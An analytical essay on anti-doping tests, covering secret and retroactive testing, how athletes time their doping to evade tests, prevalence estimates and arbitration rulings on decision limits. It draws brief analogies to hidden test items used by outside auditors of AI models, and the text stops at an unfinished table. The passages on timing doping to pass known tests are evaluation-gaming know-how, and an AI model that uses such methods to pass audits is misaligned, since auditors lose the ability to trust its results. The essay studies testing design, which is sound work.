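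In 2009 the French anti-doping agency, AFLD, announced that it had retested samples from 17 riders in the 2008 Tour for CERA. Cyclingnews' *AFLD* reported that all 17 were negative. This is some evidence that CERA use was not widespread in the race, but the sample is small. If AFLD had picked the riders at random and its test never missed the drug, 17 negatives would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 16% of riders having used it. The share could be higher if the test sometimes missed the drug.

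### Why the surprise works only once

A new test stops being a surprise once testers charge the first athlete. An accused athlete can ask for the laboratory's data, and a charge based on a method that no outsider may examine would invite legal objections. Other laboratories also need the method to run the test. In late October 2003 USADA supplied THG reference material to every accredited laboratory and UCLA sent them its procedure, so anyone still taking THG could expect to fail.

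Athletes who dope respond quickly to news of a new test. In the late 1990s, Catlin's laboratory worked on a test that distinguishes manufactured testosterone from the body's own by measuring the ratio of two forms of carbon. According to Catlin, many athletes stopped using testosterone once they knew about the test.

A well-known test is still useful, because it makes the drug it detects too risky to take. But it can't surprise athletes again, so testers who want to do that need a new undisclosed method. In the ten-area example, by contrast, an auditor that has tests for all ten areas can draw three new ones every year with little extra work.

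Both laboratories discovered their drugs through outside help rather than by screening athletes. Catlin had a coach's syringe, and WADA had Roche's cooperation. Routine screening looks for compounds that the laboratory already knows. In 2002 an analyst at UCLA did spot norbolethone, a steroid from the 1960s that was never marketed, but only because she had seen its peak before. Peaks that nobody recognised went into a binder, and several dozen were awaiting investigation the following year. Longman and Drape concluded that THG would undoubtedly have stayed unknown without the coach.

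An anonymous tip also revealed a second designer steroid, desoxy-methyl-testosterone (DMT), this time in e-mails that WADA couldn't trace. Christiane Ayotte, who ran the Montreal laboratory, told reporters that athletes had probably not used it yet. She saw no need to retest old samples because DMT contained markers of steroids that laboratories could already detect.

Anti-doping bodies now ask for tips systematically. The International Testing Agency, which runs anti-doping programmes for more than 75 sports federations and event organisers, says it received 68% more reports through its confidential platform in 2024 than in 2023. Another approach, which Catlin proposed in 2003, was for laboratories to invent likely drugs themselves and have tests ready. He and other scientists thought that dealing with doping adequately would cost at least $50 million over five years, whereas the grant for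 identifying THG was about $100,000.

An outside auditor of AI models has similar sources. The developer, like Roche, has the product long before anyone else, and its employees may know about problems that no standard test would reveal. Hidden test items help the auditor measure a hazard it already knows to look for, but they don't help much with one that nobody has described to it.

### How users change what they do

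Doping is often detectable for less time than its benefits last. In 2003, UCLA's specialists found it hard to detect EPO more than about a week after use, and many athletes stopped taking it before a competition. The obvious response is to test athletes without notice during training. The French anti-doping agency, AFLD, did half of its testing outside competition in 2024, according to its *Activity Report 2024* (2025).

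Some users then switched to smaller doses, which leave smaller traces that disappear sooner. Laboratories responded with more sensitive methods, including tests for breakdown products that stay in the body longer.

Others looked for new compounds. THG was one, while norbolethone was an old drug that somebody had revived. Olivier Rabin, WADA's science director, told Chemistry World that DMT took far more complex chemistry to make than THG. These drugs were still banned, because the List also covers steroids it doesn't name if they resemble ones it does.

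American criminal law was easier to evade. A 1990 act named 27 steroids and set four conditions for adding others, including proof that the substance promotes muscle growth. A Drug Enforcement Administration official told senators in 2004 that the agency had been unable to add androstenedione, which the body turns into testosterone, because it had no accepted way to prove that the substance promotes muscle growth (Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control, *Abuse of Anabolic Steroids and Their Precursors by Adolescent Amateur Athletes*, 2005). At the same hearing, Catlin said that more designer steroids "almost certainly" existed.

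If the threshold for a positive test is published, athletes who dope can try to stay below it. The standard test for testosterone measured its ratio to a related hormone, and in 2003 a ratio above 6 to 1 counted as positive. Athletes could use testosterone and still keep their ratio below that limit. The test could also flag athletes who weren't doping, because a few had naturally higher ratios.

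The biological passport tracks an athlete's blood values over months and years and flags changes that are unlikely to be natural, so testers don't need to know which drug caused them. Bob Stapleton, who ran the Columbia cycling team, told Stokes in 2008 that it would end the race between new drugs and new tests. But an athlete who dopes and has access to private blood tests can learn roughly what range looks normal and try to stay inside it. The passport probably still limits how much that athlete can gain, since large changes risk being flagged. Illness, altitude and other innocent causes can also change the values. Sports use the passport mainly for endurance events.

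### When the laboratory works for the evaders

The accredited anti-doping laboratory in Moscow took part in Russia's state doping scheme. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, supplied athletes with a mixture of steroids and knew what the laboratory's instruments could detect. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, reported in 2016 that the laboratory had recorded positive samples as negative on the sports ministry's orders. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff and security officers swapped athletes' urine at night for clean urine collected earlier. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had taken part in the scheme or benefited from it between 2011 and 2015.

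Numbering the bottles gave no protection, because athletes told officials their sample numbers. Keeping the testing methods more secret would not have helped either, because an accredited laboratory has to know them to do its work. The evidence again came from insiders, first a former employee of the Russian anti-doping agency and his wife, a runner, and later Rodchenkov himself.

WADA has been trying to reduce the number of people who can do this. In June 2026 a working group recommended that the host country's anti-doping agency have no part in planning tests, choosing athletes or managing results at major events, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). An independent body would do those jobs, as already happens at the Olympics. Hidden AI tests have the same weakness if the people who hold the test items answer to the developer,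 or to a government that wants its own companies to pass.

### How much doping the tests miss

The THG and CERA cases include only people who were caught, so we can't use them to estimate how many users escaped detection or how many athletes stayed clean because they feared a test they hadn't heard of. A secret test would produce no cases if it deterred everyone or if it detected nothing. To judge a testing programme, we need an independent estimate of how many athletes dope.

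The positive rate does not provide that estimate. Laboratories reported 4,596 positives from 322,050 samples in 2017, or 1.43%, and 1.42% in 2018, according to WADA (2020). The rate has since fallen to 0.77% in 2022 and 0.80% of 288,865 samples in 2023, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. AFLD reported 0.75% for its own programme in 2024. The fall might reflect less doping, better evasion, or a change in whom the agencies test.

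Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. India's anti-doping agency had a positive rate of 3.6% in 2024 and China's had 0.2%, according to *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025). A high rate can come from widespread doping or from testers who choose their targets well.

Suppose 14% of athletes dope during a year, and each of them would fail a test on 20 days of that year. If every test fell on a random day, the positive rate would be 0.14 × 20/365, or about 0.77%. A rate below 1% is therefore compatible with one athlete in seven doping. If those athletes knew the test dates in advance and timed their doping so that they would pass on those dates, the rate would be zero.

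Researchers have tried to get round the problem by asking athletes in a way that protects them. In one common design, a random device that only the athlete sees selects either a question about doping or a harmless question, such as whether a relative's birthday falls in the first half of the year. The researcher sees a yes or a no without knowing which question it answers. If p is the chance of getting the doping question, q the share who would say yes to the harmless one, and y the share who say yes overall, then the share who have doped is

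d = (y − (1 − p)q) / p.

With p at two thirds, q at one half and 30% of athletes saying yes, d is 20%.

*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of this general kind with 46,052 participants. The review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* gives the results of the best-known survey, which covered 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011.

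| Athletes | Positive tests | Survey estimate for the past year |
|---|---|---|
| World Athletics Championships, 2011 | 0.5% | 43.6% |
| Pan Arab Games, 2011 | 3.6% | 57.1% |
| Competitive athletes in several sports, pooled studies | About 1% a year worldwide | 14.1% (95% interval 8.9% to 21.1%) |

The pooled estimate for doping at any time in an athlete's life was 22.6%. All these figures depend on athletes following the instructions, and many don't. Sagoe and colleagues estimated that 29% failed to comply on average, though fewer than half of the studies had measured this. If only 5% of athletes had doped but 20% of respondents answered at random, the design above would give an estimate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. Athletes who always say no to protect themselves lower the estimate.

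Random answers pull the result toward 50%, so they can't explain the 57.1% at the Pan Arab Games on their own. But the 2011 figures are still disputed. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) revisited them in light of other evidence, and *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) compared the two survey methods used at the events. Sagoe and colleagues note that changing a survey's assumptions can change its estimate markedly. Many more athletes probably dope than fail tests, but it is much less certain whether the true figure is nearer 5% or 40%.

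Deterrence is harder still to measure. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found no difference in admitted doping between sports that USADA considers high-risk and those it considers low-risk. Athletes in the highest-risk group usually face the most tests and must name an hour every day when testers can find them. Heavier testing may have reduced their doping to the level of the others, but USADA may also have misjudged which sports carry the most risk, or athletes in those sports may be less willing to admit doping. An agency could distinguish between these explanations by randomly varying the number of surprise tests among similar groups of athletes and then surveying all of them.

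## What retesting stored samples revealed

A laboratory that finds nothing in an athlete's urine can freeze the rest and retest it years later. The athlete knows which drugs the List bans and how long the sample will be stored, but she can't know what laboratories will be able to detect by then. Don Catlin had to keep his work on THG quiet for three months to surprise anyone. Retesting stored samples doesn't require that secrecy, because insiders can't leak a test that hasn't been developed yet.

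### Eight years, then ten

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored samples since the Athens Games of 2004, according to the IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. It kept them for eight years at first, and for ten since Rio 2016. Before the Tokyo Games it also set aside up to $5 million to store samples from the months leading up to the event, when athletes are more likely to be taking steroids than on the day they compete.

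The World Anti-Doping Code, including its 2027 edition, allows WADA or the organisation that ordered a test to have a negative sample analysed again. Officials must notify the athlete, or make a reasonable attempt to, within ten years of the date of the alleged violation, but the final decision can come later. In October 2026 the International Testing Agency (ITA) announced that the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov had lost his 15th place at Rio because of a sample he gave on 12 August 2016. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) made the decision ten years and five weeks after he gave the sample.

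Choosing when to retest is difficult because each analysis uses up some of the urine (an auditor who archived an AI model could test the copy as often as it liked). The IOC (2017) said it prefers to wait until near the end of the storage period unless a promising new test appears. But waiting lets athletes who doped go on competing. For the Rio samples, the ITA (2023) planned to retest athletes who were still active first, finishing before the 2024 Paris Games, and the others in 2025.

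The IOC does keep one part of the programme secret, its plan for choosing samples, on the grounds that "the more unpredictable testing is, the more effective the deterrence". Athletes can guess part of the plan, since the IOC has said it concentrates on successful athletes and groups with a higher risk of doping.

### How a longer detection window works

The first big round of retests came six months after the 2008 Beijing Games, when laboratories used a new blood test for CERA, the long-lasting form of EPO, on all the serum samples from the Games. Six athletes tested positive and the IOC sanctioned five of them. The five included Rashid Ramzi of Bahrain, who had won a gold medal in athletics, and Stefan Schumacher, a German cyclist whose blood also contained CERA at that year's Tour de France.

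Most later cases involved much older drugs. In *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results*, Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues counted 142 athletes from the Athens, Beijing and London Games who were caught by retests. Laboratories found traces of synthetic anabolic steroids in 90% of them. The two most common were stanozolol, the drug for which the sprinter Ben Johnson lost his Olympic title in 1988, and dehydrochloromethyltestosterone (DHCMT), which East German coaches gave to their athletes in the 1970s. Laboratories could already detect both drugs at the time of the Games, but only for a limited period after the last dose.

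The body breaks a steroid down into compounds called metabolites, which pass into the urine. Some are plentiful at first but disappear within days. Others, called long-term metabolites, appear in smaller amounts but take weeks to clear. Before a laboratory can test for one, somebody has to discover it, work out its structure and show that it comes from the banned drug. The laboratory then has to set its instruments to detect that compound at very low concentrations.

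Suppose the concentration of a metabolite halves every h days after the last dose. If it starts at C, and the laboratory can detect anything down to L, the test works for

T = h × log₂(C / L) days.

Suppose a steroid has two metabolites, and a laboratory can detect as little as 1 unit of either. The first metabolite starts at 64 units and halves every 2 days, so the laboratory can detect it for 12 days. The second starts at 8 units but halves every 10 days, so the laboratory can detect it for 30 days.

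An athlete who knows about the 12-day window might stop 20 days before the Games to be safe. By the Games, the first metabolite has fallen to about 0.06 units and the laboratory reports a negative. The second is still at 2 units, but nobody tests for it yet. If chemists discover it five years later, the laboratory can thaw the same urine and find it, as long as the compound has survived storage.

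More sensitive instruments also extend the window. If the laboratory could detect 0.25 units instead of 1, it could detect the first metabolite for 4 more days and the second for 20 more. The athlete in this example would still pass a test for the first, so discovering the second matters more than making the machine more sensitive.

Kolliari-Turner and colleagues concluded that the athletes had timed their doping so that the tests of the day would miss it. Chemists described a long-term metabolite of the steroid metandienone in 2006, several for DHCMT in 2012 and new ways to detect stanozolol in 2013. Grigory Rodchenkov, the Moscow laboratory director who supplied Russian athletes with steroids, co-wrote the 2012 paper with another chemist. The Olympic retests later found DHCMT 100 times, and 41 of the 142 athletes were Russian. Some athletes have since disputed at CAS whether a long-term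 metabolite proves they took the drug.

### What the retests found

*Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (Wassong, 2026) compiles results for the last five summer Games. The table adds percentages and the latest count for Rio.

| Games | Tests at the Games | Positive at the time | Samples retested | Positive on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
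| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 (0.13%) | 1,053 | 54 (5.1%) |
| London 2012 | About 5,000 | 7 (0.14%) | 2,727 | 73 (2.7%) |
| Rio 2016 | 4,882 | 6 (0.12%) | No final figure | 11 |
| Tokyo 2020 | 6,184 | 11 (0.18%) | Possible until 2031 | No figure yet |
| Paris 2024 | 6,130 | 5 (0.08%) | Possible until 2034 | No figure yet |

Wassong gives ten positives for Rio, the total the ITA (2026) announced in January. Seven of those were new that month. Four of the seven athletes were weightlifters, and one of the seven had won a medal, according to the Associated Press' *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026). In March the ITA (2026) reported another positive from a weightlifter's sample, bringing the total to eleven. These are laboratory findings, and some of the cases may not end in a sanction.

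Other sources give different totals, mostly because they stopped counting at different times. The IOC's figure for the Beijing retests is 65. Wassong's 54 is probably an interim count, because the IOC's dated list of decisions reaches 54 on 25 November 2016, and the IOC had issued 62 sanctions by March 2017 (IOC, 2017). For London, the IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2020) lists 65 retest cases as of April 2020, while the ITA's final count was 73 (ITA, 2022). The IOC also counts seven violations during the Beijing Games and nine during the London Games, slightly more than Wassong does.

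Counting 65 cases raises the Beijing retest rate from 5.1% to 6.2%. But five of those cases came from the early CERA tests, and the 1,053 samples may not include that round. Without those five, the rate is 5.7%. The test totals are also rounded, but the Congressional Research Service's *2016 Rio Games* gives 4,770 tests for Beijing and 5,051 for London, and using those figures hardly changes the percentages.

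None of these rates measures how many Olympians were doping, because officials chose the samples they thought most likely to be positive. The ITA selected London samples by sport, country, individual risk and information from investigations. Suppose 100 of 5,000 samples contain a drug that only a new test can detect. If officials retest 1,000 samples from the riskiest groups and find 60 of the 100, 6% of the retests are positive, although only 2% of all the samples contain the drug.

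The London figures fit this pattern. By November 2017, the IOC had handled 44 cases from 584 selected samples (7.5%), excluding a separate inquiry into Russian athletes. By the time the ITA had retested 2,727 samples, the rate had dropped to 2.7%. The testers had probably started with the most suspicious samples.

Dividing all known cases by all tests at the Games avoids this problem. On the IOC's count, Beijing had 72 cases in 4,800 tests, or 1.5%. London had about 80 in 5,000, or 1.6%, if we add the ITA's 73 to Wassong's seven. Both rates are more than ten times those found at the time. Even these are probably too low, because officials retested only about a fifth of the Beijing samples and just over half of the London ones, and the newer tests still can't detect everything.

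### Medals that changed hands

Kolliari-Turner and colleagues also found that known doping violations had affected 134 summer Olympic medals from 1968 to 2012. Officials discovered the violation during the Games in only 26% of these cases and afterwards in the other 74%. The IOC's retests revealed it in 57% of all cases, and in 17% officials learned later of a violation that dated from before the Games.

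The share of affected medals involving a later discovery is even higher for the Games with large retesting programmes, at 46 of 50 for Beijing and 38 of 40 for London. The IOC had no comparable stored samples from the Games before 2004, so the overall figure of 74% probably understates how many violations the original tests missed. It also leaves out medallists whose doping nobody has discovered.

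Weightlifting lost the most medals. Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021) reported in *Doping practices in international weightlifting* that retests of the Beijing and London samples caught 61 weightlifters, 34 of them medallists. In the men's under-94 kg event in London, eight lifters failed retests, including all three medallists. Every lifter from Romania and Moldova who competed in London also failed a retest.

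Weightlifting had also failed to keep the timing of its tests secret. An independent investigation concluded in 2020 that the international federation's president, Tamás Aján, had disclosed confidential dates for testing outside competition, and may have let certain countries or athletes learn of them. An athlete who knew the dates could avoid failing a surprise test during training, and he could pass the expected test at the Olympics by stopping steroids in time. Neither precaution protected him from a test developed after he gave the sample.

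Storing samples doesn't help if the bottle contains the wrong urine, as happened at Sochi. It also can't reveal doping that left no trace in the sample, so Kolliari-Turner and colleagues called for more tests in the months before the Games as well as longer storage elsewhere.

### The cost of late justice

Results of the retests that affected medals were announced an average of 6.8 years after the Games. By then the athletes had enjoyed the ceremonies, publicity and prize money. Ilya Ilin, a weightlifter from Kazakhstan, won gold in Beijing and London and kept both titles until November 2016.

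The IOC waits until all appeals are over before reallocating medals. It doesn't always get the originals back, so it keeps a stock of blank medals. After the London Games it withdrew 31 medals but reallocated 46, because disqualifying a winner can move the athletes in second, third and fourth place up to gold, silver and bronze.

The American shot-putter Adam Nelson came second in Athens in 2004 and received the gold medal nine years later from an Olympic official in an airport food court. Since 2018 the IOC has offered athletes in his position six kinds of ceremony, including one at the next Games, but it can't recover the sponsorship they might have earned as champions.

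Critics of the system argue that spectators also lose something, because nobody can be sure who won until the storage period ends. Keeping samples for less time would settle results sooner, but some of those results would be wrong.

### Does the threat of a retest deter athletes?

Criminologists expect punishment to deter people more when it is certain, severe and quick. Storing samples makes punishment more certain but slower. The longer an agency keeps a sample, the more likely somebody is to invent a test that catches the athlete, but the further away the punishment seems when the athlete decides whether to dope.

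*Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) reports that athletes in an earlier study thought later detection deterred doping only half as much as detection soon after the sample. The figure seems to come from *What Would Kim Do* (Huybers and Mazanov, 2012), a study of the choices athletes expect a hypothetical athlete to make. That study measured opinions about doping decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

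Later detection can deter doping substantially even if athletes give it half the weight of immediate detection. Suppose an athlete who dopes has a 5% chance of failing the first test, and storing his sample adds a 20% chance that a later test will catch him. At half weight, that 20% counts as 10%, so the combined threat is as strong as a 15% chance of immediate detection, triple the deterrent without storage. If new methods added only 2 percentage points, storage would hardly change his decision.

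Westmattelmann and colleagues surveyed 146 German cyclists and track and field athletes. On a scale from 1 (not effective) to 5 (very effective), the athletes rated more retesting 3.73 on average. They rated better detection methods highest, at 4.29, and more frequent tests 3.63. The athletes chose whether to take part, so those who did may have had stronger views on doping than their teammates.

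The record of the Games doesn't clearly show whether storing samples deters doping. Athletes knew from 2004 that the IOC was storing samples, and by the end of 2009 they knew that two Beijing medallists had lost their medals because of retests. Retests still caught 28 medallists from London. Paul Dimeo and Verner Møller, two academic critics of anti-doping policy, take this as a sign that storage has a limited deterrent effect. But Beijing had 43 medallists caught with far fewer retests than London, so some athletes may have become more careful by then.

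Fear of retests may have contributed to the lower number of positives from the Rio retests, which found eleven, but there are other possible explanations. Laboratories already knew about many of the long-term metabolites when they first analysed the Rio samples, so there were fewer positives left to find. Russia's track and field team was also missing from Rio because it was suspended.

Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, tried to isolate the effect with a simulation. Their simulated athletes compete for prize money and decide whether to dope. After each event, a laboratory tests the top three and seven others chosen at random, and each test has a 20% chance of catching someone who doped. Retests of stored samples become more effective as testing methods improve.

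Doping fell when the simulated agency stored more samples or kept them longer, and fell most when it did both, though each further increase had less effect. The researchers assumed that no clean athlete ever tests positive and specified how athletes respond to risk, so we can't use the model to determine how large the effect is in real sport. Westmattelmann and colleagues also cite a game-theory model by Goetsch and Salzmann, in which an agency deters more doping by choosing retests strategically than by choosing them at random.

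### The clenbuterol findings from Beijing

Some positive retests did not lead to a public case. In April 2017 the German broadcaster ARD reported that laboratories had found clenbuterol in several stored samples from Beijing, and that the IOC had neither charged the athletes nor announced the findings. Clenbuterol is an asthma drug that some athletes take to build muscle. Some farmers, including some in China, have given it to livestock, so people can absorb traces of it by eating meat.

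The IOC confirmed the findings and said they involved athletes from several countries and sports, with all concentrations below one nanogram (a billionth of a gram) per millilitre. WADA had seen no pattern suggesting deliberate use and had advised the IOC not to pursue the cases.

Contaminated meat is a plausible explanation for the clenbuterol in samples from a Games in China. But no amount of clenbuterol was permitted at the time, and athletes elsewhere had faced hearings over tiny amounts. The Beijing athletes were spared hearings because of criteria that neither they nor their rivals could have found in the rules.

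Publishing the names could have damaged the reputations of people who had done nothing wrong. But the IOC could have left out the names and published the number of findings, the concentrations and its reasons for closing the cases. Outsiders could then have checked whether it was treating similar cases alike. In 2019 WADA introduced a public rule for low levels of clenbuterol. Laboratories now report 5 nanograms per millilitre or less as an "atypical finding", and officials must investigate whether meat could explain it before deciding whether to bring a charge.

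## What tribunals decided when athletes challenged the tests

An athlete who tests positive, either at the event or when a stored sample is retested years later, can argue at a hearing that the test is unsound. To do that, she needs to know how the laboratory reached its result, which may include details that WADA wants to keep from athletes who dope. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears appeals in doping cases, has had to decide how much of this information she may see and what should happen if the evidence behind a test is missing.

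### What the athlete has to disprove

The organisation that brings the case must prove it to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel, a standard between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. But under Article 3.2.1 of WADA's 2027 Code, panels presume that a testing method or decision limit is valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientists, or if it has been through peer review. A limit can therefore qualify for this presumption even if WADA never publishes the data behind it.

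The athlete can dispute whether WADA met those conditions, or try to show that the method is wrong even if it did. She needs to persuade the panel only on the balance of probability, but she must first tell WADA what she is challenging and why. WADA then has ten days from receiving her notice and the case file to join the proceedings or offer evidence. At CAS, the panel must appoint a scientific expert to advise it if WADA asks for one, but the article doesn't give the athlete the same right.

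Panels also presume that an accredited laboratory followed the rules for handling and analysing samples. An athlete who disputes this has to show a specific departure from the rules that could reasonably have caused the positive result. If she does, the anti-doping organisation has to prove that the departure didn't cause it.

Athletes can't challenge some thresholds. For certain drugs, WADA tells laboratories not to report a positive below a minimum reporting level. An athlete can't contest where WADA set the level or which drugs have one. She also can't argue that her true concentration was just below it, because the laboratory only has to estimate the concentration.

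### Veerpalu and the growth hormone test

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, gave a blood sample to a WADA officer in January 2011. A laboratory in Cologne found signs of synthetic growth hormone, and that August the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years. FIS's panel had considered itself in no position to review a method that WADA had approved. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) did review the method, and gave its decision in March 2013 in *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*.

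Growth hormone is hard to test for because everybody makes it. The body releases it in about ten bursts a day, and its concentration in the blood can vary 500-fold. The test therefore measures the ratio between different forms of the hormone. The body makes several forms in fairly stable proportions, while the synthetic drug contains only one, so an injection raises that form's share.

Laboratories measured the ratio with two kits that use different antibodies. A man tested positive only if his A and B samples both exceeded 1.81 on kit 1 and 1.68 on kit 2. All four of Veerpalu's readings were above the limits. The closest to its limit was 2.00, from his B sample on kit 2.

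Veerpalu wanted the kits and the data WADA had used to validate them. FIS replied that WADA had good reason to supply the kits only to accredited laboratories, because doctors and athletes could otherwise reverse-engineer the test and find ways to beat it. The panel accepted this. A peer-reviewed article had already explained how the test worked, independent experts and accredited laboratories had checked it, and no rule required WADA to publish the underlying data. He also pointed out that the American football players' union had been trying to get validation data from WADA, but the panel considered that irrelevant because the union's dispute was part of a wider negotiation with the league.

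The scientists who developed the test also produced the kits and were FIS's main expert witnesses. The panel thought they were very unlikely to risk their reputations by hiding a flaw. This is one of the panel's weaker arguments, since hiding a flaw is only risky if an outsider can find it. But the panel had also questioned the witnesses in detail about the chemistry, and concluded that the test itself was reliable.

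### Why the limits failed

WADA had designed the decision limits to have a specificity of 99.99%, meaning they would wrongly flag no more than one clean sample in 10,000. The Court of Arbitration for Sport panel held that FIS had to prove the limits met this standard, and found that it hadn't.

WADA started with samples from 300 athletes. The African athletes tended to have higher ratios than the white athletes, so WADA couldn't combine the two groups. To protect clean athletes, it based the limits on the African athletes' higher ratios. After it excluded women and samples with too little hormone, the limits relied on 45 men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

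A group of 48 people is very unlikely to include a one-in-10,000 reading. If none of them exceeds a limit, we can conclude from the count alone only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 6% of clean men would exceed it. To estimate a limit that only one in 10,000 would exceed, statisticians have to fit a curve to the readings and extend it beyond them.

The result then depends heavily on the curve. Suppose clean men's ratios average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the ratios follow a lognormal distribution, one man in 10,000 will be above 1.94. If they follow a gamma distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has a thinner upper tail, one in 10,000 will be above 1.76. A man with a reading of 1.85 would pass under the lognormal limit but fail under the gamma limit. If laboratories used the gamma limit when the ratios were in fact lognormal, they would wrongly flag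 about one clean sample in 2,300.

WADA had used the lognormal curve to set the limits and the gamma curve in two later studies meant to confirm them. It switched because the lognormal curve fitted the later data badly. But FIS and its witnesses first told the panel that WADA had used the lognormal curve throughout, and FIS disclosed the switch only in December 2012, six months after the hearing. The panel did not think anyone had tried to mislead it, and it accepted that different data may require different curves. But it noted that the lognormal curve would have produced significantly higher limits from the later data, and it wasn't prepared to rely on the gamma curve without reservation.

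The panel also couldn't tell which samples WADA had left out of its studies, or why. In the last study, WADA had excluded seven samples as suspicious, affected by the drug or in poor condition. Excluding athletes who doped is reasonable, since the limit should be based on clean ones. But if WADA also excluded clean men with unusually high ratios, it would have set the limit too low to protect them. The panel recommended that WADA document every future exclusion and the reason for it.

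FIS also said that Veerpalu's earlier test results had been suspiciously high, but it failed to supply the laboratory documents and collection reports, so the panel refused to consider those results.

It also cited the test's record of 12 positives in more than 10,000 tests. Four of the 12 athletes had admitted using the hormone, one had a medical exemption, three had accepted the finding, and four cases were still open. Veerpalu objected that athletes may confess to get a shorter ban, or accept a finding because they can't afford to fight it. The objection is fair, but even if all 12 positives had been wrong, the error rate would have been about 0.12%. The record is much stronger evidence than the original 48 men provide, but it isn't enough to establish a rate of 0.01%.

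The panel wrote that there were "many factors in this case which tend to indicate" that Veerpalu had taken growth hormone. It still overturned his ban, and ordered FIS to pay 10,000 Swiss francs towards his costs, partly because of the late disclosure.

Under this decision, athletes had no right to WADA's test kits, and laboratories can even conceal that a test exists until they have used it, as they did with CERA in 2008. But WADA had also withheld the evidence that its limits worked, and without it the panel couldn't tell a man who had doped from a clean man with an unusual ratio. An AI auditor could similarly withhold its test items from a developer, but if the developer could appeal, the auditor would need to show somebody how it set the pass mark and which results it left out.

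Veerpalu might find it harder to win under the 2027 Code. The panel in his case required FIS to prove from the start that the limits were valid, but under the Code he would have to overcome a presumption that they were. WADA could also rely on having consulted scientists, even though FIS had no evidence that anyone had peer-reviewed the limits.

### How WADA repaired the limits

After losing the argument about Veerpalu's limits, WADA asked two teams of statisticians, from McGill University in Montreal and Descartes University in Paris, to calculate new ones. They used 21,943 measurements that accredited laboratories had made between 2009 and 2013, including 5,092 from men on kit 2. They reported excluding the results of nine athletes who had admitted doping or accepted their sanctions, but kept the results of three men who had appealed, however extreme those looked. A journal accepted their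 joint paper in June 2014 after peer review.

The limit for men stayed at 1.81 on kit 1 but rose 11% on kit 2, from 1.68 to 1.87, so the panel had been right to worry about the kit 2 limit.

WADA used the new study against Juha Lallukka, a Finnish cross-country skier who had tested positive in September 2011. Two Finnish tribunals had cleared him in 2013 because of the Veerpalu decision. The second had seen an early version of the new study but would not rely on it until other scientists had examined it. WADA appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), the panel found that the published version answered the earlier objections. The panel banned Lallukka for two years, less the 602 days he had already served under a provisional suspension.

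CAS had ruled on a third case earlier that year, before the new limits came out. The German cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz lost because the panel thought his ratios were too high to be natural, whatever the exact limit was. The table gives the three men's readings, where A and B are the two samples.

| | Kit 1, A | Kit 2, A | Kit 1, B | Kit 2, B | Decision at CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerpalu | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.73 | 2.00 | Cleared, 2013 |
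| Sinkewitz | 2.45 | 2.43 | 3.16 | 2.34 | Found guilty, February 2014 |
| Lallukka | 3.74 | 2.82 | 3.44 | 2.65 | Banned, November 2014 |
| Limit for men from 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.81 | 1.68 | |
| Limit for men from 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.87 | |

All four of Veerpalu's readings were also above the 2014 limits, so he would have failed under those limits too. He won because WADA hadn't documented its calculations properly. The decision may have cleared a guilty man, but it also led WADA to correct a limit that was too low and publish its reasoning.

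Lallukka argued that it was unfair to judge a 2011 sample by a 2014 study. The Court of Arbitration for Sport panel replied that a decision limit is a piece of evidence, and that the rule he broke, the ban on the drug, had not changed. New evidence can therefore count against an athlete in an old case. But the panel let him keep the results from the periods when he had been free to compete.

The new limits still depend on a fitted curve. Even if none of 5,092 clean men exceeded a limit, WADA could conclude from the count alone only that fewer than about one in 1,700 clean men would. To demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000 by counting, it would need about 30,000 clean samples, none above the limit. But other statisticians can now check the curve and the exclusions.

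Checking them costs money. Lallukka said the new study left some questions open but that he couldn't afford to back this up. CAS had offered to pay for travel and expert witnesses at a hearing, but he preferred a decision based on the documents. CAS refused his request for more aid, and he submitted no evidence that the study was wrong. A small AI developer with no statisticians of its own could have the same difficulty checking a published pass mark.

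### Berry's argument about false positives

The best-known criticism of doping statistics came out of the earlier case of Floyd Landis, the American cyclist who won the 2006 Tour de France and tested positive for synthetic testosterone after stage 17. American arbitrators threw out the initial screening result because the laboratory had not followed proper procedures, but they convicted him on the follow-up tests. He lost his appeal in June 2008.

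A few weeks later, Donald Berry, a biostatistician at a cancer centre in Texas, argued in a *Nature* commentary, *The science of doping* (Berry, 2008), that nobody knew how often the laboratory's test was wrong. A member of Landis's defence team had given him the laboratory's data, and he had been a paid witness for another accused athlete in 1997.

Landis had provided eight urine samples during the race, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v/ USADA* (2008) records. If a test has specificity s, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n clean samples fails is

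1 − sⁿ.

With a specificity of 95%, a clean rider has a 34% chance of failing at least one of eight tests. Berry put the number of samples in the race at about 126, which makes at least one false positive very likely unless the specificity is much higher.

| Specificity of one test | At least one false positive in 8 clean samples | At least one in 126 clean samples |
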